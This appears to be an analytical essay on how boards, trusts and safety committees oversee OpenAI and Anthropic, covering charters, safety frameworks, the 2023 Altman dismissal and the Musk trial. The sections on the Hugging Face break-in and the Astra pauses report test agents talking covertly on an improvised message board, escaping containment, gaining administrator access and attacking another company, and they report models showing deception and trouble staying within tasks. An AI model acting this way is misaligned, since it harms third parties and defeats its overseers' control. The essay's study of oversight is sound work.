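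The agreements also gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring, until late October 2026, to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. As of early September it had not named one. It had appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer. The first annual public report on OpenAI's progress toward its mission, also due around late October, had not appeared either. Missing the director deadline would break a written commitment to two attorneys general and give them clear grounds to act, while a late or vague report would be harder to act on.

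The SSC's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone on the nonprofit's staff works on overseeing the company, though the agreements require the company to provide the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI's structure to be stronger, so it has a reason to emphasize gaps, and OpenAI may have assigned staff without saying so. If it hasn't, the committee depends on the managers it oversees for information, and Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas found that outside directors do worst in that situation.

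All of this rests on agreements that the parties could change. Jesse Fried told Fortune he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the deal if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. OpenAI can't simply discard the arrangement, because the company began as a charity that both states regulate. But whether the arrangement lasts then depends on two elected officials, who face some of the same pressures as legislators.

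### Four seats and three seats at Anthropic

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills four of them through a special share and can remove the directors it elects. Another special share, held by a company owned by the seven founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which cites the amended prospectus. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that those matters include electing the other three directors. The founders can therefore fill those seats without anyone else's support.

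Investors used to have more say over Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board in early October, before the company went public. Dario and Daniela Amodei held two seats elected by holders of common stock, and Yasmin Razavi held the seventh, which belonged to investors with preferred stock. Public shareholders now cannot fill any seat over the founders' objection.

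Each founder has one vote inside the founders' company, and a majority decides how to use the special share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Four of the seven founders can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote, though all seven together own about an eighth of the company. Fortune reported from the October filing that this control lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board then becomes staggered, meaning only some seats come up for election each year. Staggering slows down anyone trying to win control by buying shares, though a buyer couldn't win a board majority anyway while the trust kept its four seats.

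The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly. It has to act through the directors it elects to four board seats, and they have to agree with one another. The trust also loses its majority if one of those seats is empty. This happened briefly in early October, when the board had three trust-elected directors and three others. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so if the three trust-elected directors had voted to delay a model and the others had voted against, Amodei could have decided the outcome.

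### Who the trustees are and what they gain

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust is designed to have five trustees. In October 2026 it had four: Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). None of them built a career in AI, though Stubbs has written about AI in research and advises the US government on defense technology.

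Anthropic says the trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. Trustees can still be paid, and the trust agreement, the document most likely to set the terms, was not public in October. Trustees can also gain later by taking a job at the company. The fifth seat became vacant in August when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on the company as a trustee. But a trustee who might one day want such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who would offer it, even without owning shares. A rule that trustees could not work for Anthropic for, say, three years after leaving would reduce that incentive.

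Each founder has about 240 million shares, including some options and stock awards, worth around $20 billion at the offer price. If a delay cut the share price by 1%, each would lose about $200 million on paper. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would reduce the personal loss to about $40 million, still far more than the $100,000 that the shareholding director in the earlier example would have lost from a delay.

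Anthropic's audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors. Its nominating committee also includes Daniela Amodei, who is not independent, which stock exchange rules allow because a single group controls the company. The board also has a safety and risk committee. OpenAI's equivalent belongs to the nonprofit's board, so at least formally it reports to a body outside the company, while Anthropic's is part of the board it advises.

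### Whether investors can still end the trust

Since Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was created in 2023, a large majority of investors has had the power to end it, which Fried and Reiter call a kill switch. The trust's designers wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that investors would not need the trustees' consent, and that the majority required would rise as the trust gained power. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that nobody could judge the trust's strength without knowing that majority. It also pointed out that only the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, which leaves out the people the trust is meant to benefit.

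The charter that loops examined in October gave shareholders no way to override the trust, and the trust had to consent before its special share could become ordinary stock. Any such override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, also described the trust's rules as undisclosed a few days before the prospectus came out. Fortune reported that, according to the filing, the trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

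The sale of shares to the public makes it important how votes are counted. Suppose changing the trust takes 75% of the vote. If the founders' 50.1% counts, outside investors hold at most 49.9% and cannot reach 75% by themselves, while the founders need only about half of the remaining votes. The kill switch would then have passed from the investors to the founders, who could block its use or lead an attempt to use it. If only ordinary shares count, the founders have about an eighth of the vote, and investors could end the trust if roughly 86% of the rest agreed. Fried and Reiter's argument that the switch makes the trust safer for investors holds only in the second case.

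The trust's other powers are also uncertain. The 2023 design gave trustees advance notice of certain major actions, but the Wall Street Journal article says the trust can block important decisions. Perhaps the rules changed in between, or the article refers to what the trust can do through its four directors.

### The other developers

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX operate under ordinary company law, and no separate body holds their boards to a mission. Alphabet and Meta have shares that carry ten votes each, and their founders hold most of them. The table's voting figures for both companies come from their 2025 shareholder filings.

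| Company | Who can fill most board seats | Whom directors must serve | Board-level body for AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit's board, which chooses its own members | The balance required of a PBC, but only the mission on safety and security | The nonprofit's SSC, which can halt a release |
| Anthropic | The trust, which chooses its own members | The balance required of a PBC | Safety and risk committee |
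| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes | The company and its shareholders | Audit and compliance committee, as part of general risk |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | The company and its shareholders | Audit and risk oversight committee, as part of general risk |
| Microsoft | All shareholders, with one vote per share | The company and its shareholders | Environmental, social and public policy committee, which reviews responsible AI |
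| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Elon Musk | The company and its shareholders | The audit committee that any listed company must have |

Four of the six companies build AI alongside other large businesses. SpaceX's directors also oversee rockets and satellites, and Alphabet's also oversee advertising. Directors work part-time, so frontier AI safety gets only a fraction of their limited hours.

Shareholders at these companies can propose changes, but a founder with most of the votes can defeat any proposal. In 2024 Alphabet's shareholders voted down a proposal to write AI oversight into the audit committee's charter. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety, after resisting activists who had raised the subject at its annual meetings for years. Microsoft is the only company on the list whose outside shareholders could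 replace the board at the next annual meeting. The large funds that own most of its stock would probably do so only for financial reasons.

Outside directors at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft get much of their pay in shares, so their position is much like that of the shareholding director in the earlier example. OpenAI publishes less about director pay, though its nonprofit must list what it pays its directors on its yearly tax return.

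Mission guardians are unusual even outside AI. Foundations or trusts control Bosch, Patagonia, Hershey and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, but Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, point out that Bosch and Patagonia have no profit-seeking investors and that the missions of Hershey and Novo Nordisk fit well with making money. These companies' long records are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a guardian has to make a decision that costs investors billions.

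### Twelve safety frameworks

The guidance for directors on when a model is too dangerous to release is in a company's safety framework, not its charter. The framework is a policy that describes how the company will identify severe risks and what it will do about them. Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks that 12 companies had published by late 2025, using 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

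Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a lack of examples to follow can't fully explain the low scores.

Governance had the widest gap between best and typical practice. Only three of the 12 frameworks gave a board committee responsibility for overseeing risk. Seven scored zero on internal audit, the staff who check whether a company follows its own rules. Only Anthropic described a senior executive in charge of risk in any detail. Under many frameworks, the company "may consider" pausing development, but it was unclear who would make the final decision. A director who wanted to insist on a pause would find little support in such a framework.

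These scores measure what companies wrote down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ, that scoring involves judgment, and that they checked for commitments without assessing their quality. A careful company with a short document would score badly. The benchmark is also debatable, since nuclear power has had decades to learn from accidents and frontier AI hasn't. The low governance scores are harder to excuse this way, because assigning a task to a committee and naming an auditor require no new science.

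Since the study, SB 53 has made frameworks enforceable, which gives companies a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain compared it with the company's older Preparedness Framework, and found it weaker in several places:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
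|---|---|---|
| A model with critical capabilities | Development stops | No such commitment |
| Outside experts | Evaluate models and test safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Internal safety advisory group | Judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards suffice | No such responsibility |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered |

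A company can be fined for breaking the second document, while breaking the first would mostly damage its reputation. A lawyer would advise any company to arrange its promises this way, so the arrangement is weak evidence of bad faith, but it does mean that California is enforcing the less demanding document.

The older framework was also out of date. In September 2026 it didn't mention that OpenAI had two boards, or that the SSC could stop a release. In it, OpenAI said it would add safeguards for critical capabilities before any model reached them, but the company classed its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities before adding them. OpenAI had announced in August that it would rewrite the framework. Anthropic's safety and risk committee is a change in the other direction, at least on paper.

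### Powers that nobody can see in use

Even a complete set of charters and policies would not show whether anyone uses the powers in them. The SSC's chair has testified that the committee formally asked for delays twice, which those documents would not have revealed. A lack of public action is even harder to interpret, as the two quiet decades at Ben & Jerry's showed, and boards don't publish the minutes that would help explain it.

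Stokel-Walker's *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026) examines who can refuse to proceed when safety and profit conflict. The answer also depends on a company's commercial contracts. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Of that, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, more than twice the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic also has $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could pay for a while with no new models to sell. The trust's four directors have the votes to order a year's delay, but the company would still owe its suppliers.

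## How boards acted under pressure

Charters and contracts give directors power over a chief executive, but directors who use it must deal with the reactions of employees, investors and business partners. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later under pressure from all three groups.

### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's board then controlled OpenAI's business directly, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for investors, as TIME explains. The board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board but giving almost no details.

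Far more came out in the spring of 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk went to trial in Oakland. Musk helped to found OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. Several people involved in the dismissal testified under oath:

- Toner described a "pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause". It concerned Altman's honesty, his candor and his resistance to the board's oversight, according to Fortune (2026).
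- McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. Piedmont Exedra reports that she also described repeated crises and a culture in which other people copied his dishonesty.
- Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said Altman undermined her and did not always tell the truth (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026)).
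- Sutskever said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request he wrote a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

Altman attributed the dispute to misunderstandings and said he had not tried to deceive the board (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

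Many people assumed at the time that the directors had acted to stop something dangerous, and Fried and Reiter still describe the dismissal as apparently due in part to safety. The testimony supports this only indirectly. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about a model that had skipped review by an internal safety board. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she didn't think the model was a huge risk but wanted the company to set strong precedents before its models became more powerful. Musk's lawyers also alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that no board could accept this if it was true, even if the model turned out to be safe.

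The directors' main complaint was that they couldn't monitor the company because they couldn't rely on what its chief executive told them. That problem matters as much for overseeing money or staffing as it does for overseeing safety.

The directors also had little first-hand information. Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and told the court she was used to the board not being very informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Adams and Ferreira's theory of friendly boards predicts this, since a chief executive has reason to tell a strict board less.

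When the directors did get information, it came from very few people. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said most of the screenshots in his 52-page memo came from Murati. He hadn't checked some of her claims with the people they concerned, and he later realized he hadn't known whether Altman supported or opposed putting GPT-4 Turbo through the safety review. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors because he expected Altman to end the discussions if he heard of them. He may have been right to keep it secret, but as a result nobody tested the accusations before the board acted on them.

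### Why the board reversed itself

Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff all pressed the board to take Altman back. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and other employees into a new subsidiary, so the roughly 700 employees who signed a letter threatening to leave had somewhere to go. Many of them also held valuable shares in OpenAI, which was worth more than $80 billion before the dismissal. Signing was fairly safe once most of one's colleagues had signed, so the number of signatures probably overstates how strongly people felt.

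Not everyone signed for money, though. Campbell signed because she feared that Microsoft would care less about safety, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. McCauley testified that directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". If those reports were accurate, the two executives caused part of the staff revolt.

The remaining directors looked for a way to resist the pressure. They met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI's executives told them that the company would be destroyed without Altman, contrary to its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that letting it be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. A director with no duty to investors could reasonably think so, but few employees or investors would have agreed, and Sutskever did not. He said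 he signed a letter supporting Altman's return to try to save the company.

Altman came back, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors in case Altman returned. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that the Microsoft group vetoed at least two of the 14 and that one of them later joined the board. Nadella described Microsoft's input as suggestions.

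Hermalin and Weisbach's model predicts that a successful chief executive can bargain for a weaker board. OpenAI's directors at first went against this prediction when they dismissed Altman a year after ChatGPT made the company famous. But by then he was so hard to replace that he got his job back and his supporters got a say in who would oversee him.

The case meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Altman's supporters clearly set out to change who oversaw the company, and they succeeded. It is harder to show that the mission suffered. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked the same kind of safety experience and that OpenAI became more focused on products. She also testified that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving her team, which worked on the risks of more advanced AI. But if the board had held out, most of the researchers might have moved to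 Microsoft, whose directors have no duty to OpenAI's mission. The staff also had an innocent reason to reject the board's decision, because the board never properly explained it. Nadella said he "never got clarity" about what Altman was supposed to have hidden.

### A verdict about a deadline

AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that an advisory jury of nine took two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the jurors had found the suit to be an "after-the-fact contrivance", which goes well beyond a finding about a deadline. Musk complained that nobody had weighed the merits and said he would appeal (Fox 10 Phoenix's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*). He is right that the court didn't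 rule on whether Altman misled the board or whether the nonprofit failed to oversee the company. The judge had also told the lawyers early on that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI.

The remaining evidence is testimony, and most of the witnesses had something at stake. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats. Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI, as Musk does. Sutskever also testified that he holds OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion. He would lose a lot if his testimony damaged the company, which makes that testimony more believable.

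The outside directors relied partly on Sutskever's memo, and much of the memo came from Murati, so the four witnesses' accounts are not four separate confirmations. Their agreement is good evidence that the directors honestly distrusted Altman, but weaker evidence that each accusation was true.

### A board that nearly gave up control

In December 2024 the rebuilt board now faced financial pressure. OpenAI said it needed to change its structure to raise more money and would explore turning its business into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own a stake but no longer have control. Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the company completed a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. SoftBank could reduce its investment if OpenAI didn't change its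 structure by the end of the year.

OpenAI's board was responsible for protecting the company's mission, but it was going along with a plan to give up that role. OpenAI said the board intended to strengthen the nonprofit. A nonprofit with a very valuable stake could give away more money, but that wouldn't enable it to stop an unsafe release.

In April 2025, more than 50 organizations, led by LatinoProsperity and the San Francisco Foundation, petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate. Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, could insist on being heard because the law lets them protect a charity's assets and purpose. In September they met with the company and wrote to its board that the plan was "subject to review". According to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, they also raised reports linking chatbot conversations to suicides and urged the company to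 strengthen safety.

The agreement OpenAI reached in October left the nonprofit's board in charge of the business but made it easier for investors to profit (WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026)). Apart from the safety powers they preserved for the nonprofit, the two attorneys general also got ways to keep watching, which Not For Private Gain lists:

- The leaders of the nonprofit and the company must meet the attorney general's office regularly.
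- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a cut in its own rights.
- California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.
- The chair of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can observe the company's board meetings.

Nobody outside the talks knows what the directors argued for, and some directors may have welcomed the attorneys general's demands. But the public evidence indicates that outsiders kept the nonprofit in control. Schizer testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in the 2025 deal, and in Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, without adequately assessing what it got in return. A lawyer for Microsoft replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer, who was working from facts that Musk's lawyers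 gave him, said it could have had more. Neither man was really discussing the nonprofit's power to say no, which was its most important asset.

An attorney general who monitors a company through private meetings can also go easy on it without anyone noticing, because the frequency and content of the meetings are not public.

### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the SSC has used its powers also comes from Musk's lawsuit. Zico Kolter, its chair, testified in May 2026 that "there were two times" when the committee formally requested that a model be delayed. He said that on many other occasions it asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back.

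Kolter's sworn testimony is evidence of monitoring, but what it shows about the committee's influence depends on details that OpenAI hasn't published, such as which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. A request to wait for a failed test to be rerun, for example, changes the outcome only if managers would otherwise have released the model without waiting. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they objected to.

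Directors' outside interests might also make them reluctant to ask questions. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten nonprofit directors in early September as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The six include D'Angelo, the only director from the 2023 vote who is still on the board, but not Kolter. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer of OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critics' assessment of the first year after the restructuring, adds that D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman held shares in the chip company Cerebras when it signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

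On September 9, OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board and to the SSC. His appointment met OpenAI's commitment to name a second nonprofit director who doesn't sit on the company's board, about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano was previously a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so he has now had a role in protecting the mission at both companies.

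Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. A director who believes this has a strong reason, unrelated to fees or shares, to read test logs. *OpenAI Report Card* treats the appointment as closer to public relations because it came during an uproar over safety. Even if OpenAI chose him for his reputation, his vote on the committee counts the same.

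### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face by the time Christiano joined. The company had been running cybersecurity tests on models, including an unreleased one, in what it thought was an isolated environment. Not For Private Gain's account, which draws mostly on OpenAI's own disclosures, shows that people at the company had several chances to stop the tests.

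| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| From May 12 | Passed messages to each other on an improvised message board | A team noticed agents on separate tasks talking to each other but missed the significance |
| June 27 | Showed suspicious activity | Linked it to a test but advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
| July 4 | Crashed an internal server | Patched the server, then resumed the tests on July 7 |
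| July | Found another way to communicate; about 700 attacked Hugging Face over a weekend | Failed to notice for about a week |
| July 21 | | Disclosed that OpenAI's models were responsible |

Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI realized its own models were behind it. The software OpenAI uses to monitor its models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

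As far as anyone outside knows, staff made every decision in the table. Not For Private Gain leaves open whether the SSC had any part in them or had heard about the earlier problems, so outsiders can't judge the committee fairly. If managers never told it about the message board, OpenAI had the same gap as Blue Bell, the ice cream maker whose directors had no regular way to learn about contamination. If managers did tell it and the members accepted the advice that stopping wasn't required, the committee lacked either the expertise or the will to act. If the members asked for fixes that didn't work, they did their job and the engineers failed. Each case would call for a different remedy, and OpenAI could show which one applies by publishing what it told the committee and when.

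OpenAI said afterwards that the SSC would oversee its investigation. Two later events raise doubts about what that oversight covers.

The Financial Times reported that in late July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, in *OpenAI preparedness team*). Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* reports that the work went to senior staff in separate teams and that the company was streamlining before selling shares to the public.

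By early October, OpenAI had fired three safety employees. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), they had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and published a letter answering allegations about their dismissals. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the firings, but a committee that relies on a company's staff to investigate the company needs some say over whether those staff keep their jobs, and there is no public sign that the SSC had any.

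### The attorney general goes to court

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee it. He alleged that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026)). OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has yet ruled on any of the suit's claims.

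OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found (AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems. Not For Private Gain attributes those incidents to environments that an outside vendor had set up wrongly, whereas OpenAI's agents found and exploited unknown flaws in its own containment. That difference is a reasonable ground for starting with OpenAI, but not for ignoring the other labs.

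Bonta had reason to leave the company alone. AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. The suit therefore makes it hard to call him captured, even if it also serves his own interests, as it may, since he is an elected official and voters distrust the industry.

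Bonta is asking for small penalties, up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both named defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, for a company valued at $852 billion. Bonta could argue for a higher count. He also wants the court to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and order OpenAI to change its practices, which would matter far more than the fines.

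Neither of his two legal claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, depends on whether OpenAI's directors put the mission first in safety decisions, as the 2025 agreement requires. The outcome of California's suit would therefore not show whether the board kept the agreement. The suit might still produce documents that settle what the SSC knew, as Musk's suit produced Kolter's testimony.

### Who decided to slow down

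After the break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their own work. This looks like what a strict overseer would have ordered, so it matters who made the decisions.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who announced or explained it |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI slows development of its Astra model, which might have critical hacking abilities | The company |
| August 18 | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold | The company and Altman |
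| September 20 | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 | The company |
| September 28 | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October | Saachi Jain, its safety chief |
| November 30 | Anthropic delays the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks | Dario Amodei, its chief executive |

In every case, the public account came from an executive or the company, and nobody has publicly described a board vote. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company restarted its large training run on August 28 and judged Astra safe enough to release, without naming a board or committee. In November, OpenAI wrote that such judgments "may be" reviewed with an internal advisory group and overseen by the SSC (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)). If the committee had ordered a pause, OpenAI would probably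 have wanted to say so that autumn, when people were asking whether its oversight worked. But the committee may have asked for one privately, or managers may have paused because they expected it to ask.

The executives had other reasons to slow down. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, required safeguards for a model like Astra (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). California had begun investigating the break-in by early September, before the second pause. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and a second attack on another company would make them harder to sell. The new containment rules also protect OpenAI's own systems, where the agents had gained administrator access too.

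The restraint may still have been sincere. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports significant costs and delays to research, and monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. A company that cared only about revenue could have released the model with a warning. But the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so OpenAI went only weeks without a new model.

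In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, arguing that a lone pause could leave the field to less careful rivals. Yet nine months later it delayed a training run on its own, though smaller-scale research continued. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

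If they are right, the delay did little to hurt Anthropic or help the public. It came eleven days after the company's shares began trading, when Amodei held stock worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so his financial interest hardly explains it. He may have thought the delay was right. He may also have wanted to show rivals and governments that slowing down is possible, since Anthropic had called for a global pause in June.

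Anthropic said in 2024 that it expected its board to make "the decisions of consequence" on the way to transformative AI. Amodei sits on that board, and its other members may well have approved the delay. The role of the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the directors it elects is not known. Their influence would be easiest to see if they had wanted a longer delay than Amodei did.

A chief executive's decision to pause shows that the company can stop, but not that anyone could make it stop if the chief executive disagreed. Boards, trusts and safety committees exist for such disagreements. The clearest public case of directors overruling a chief executive at a frontier developer is still November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, who was reinstated five days later.

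### How these cases became public

The evidence in this section comes from a handful of cases at two companies, and outsiders know about most of them because something went wrong. This probably makes boards look worse than they are. For example, directors at several companies might face 50 hard decisions and handle 45 well and five badly. If outsiders heard about four of the failures and three of the successes, the failure rate would appear to be 57% when it was actually 10%.

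The bias can also run the other way. People learned about the agents' message board because the agents went on to attack a company that noticed and complained. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, the June 27 decision to let the test continue might have remained private. Companies can also choose to announce a pause, but nobody announces that a safety team asked for one and was refused.

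The public knows about Kolter's two delays only because a rival sued OpenAI over something else, the case reached trial, and a lawyer happened to ask a witness the right question. OpenAI could publish the date, length and reason for each delay without revealing anything useful to competitors, and could do the same for every future SSC request. Anthropic's trust could publish a similar list. Outsiders could then compare what the SSC and the trust asked for with what the companies did.
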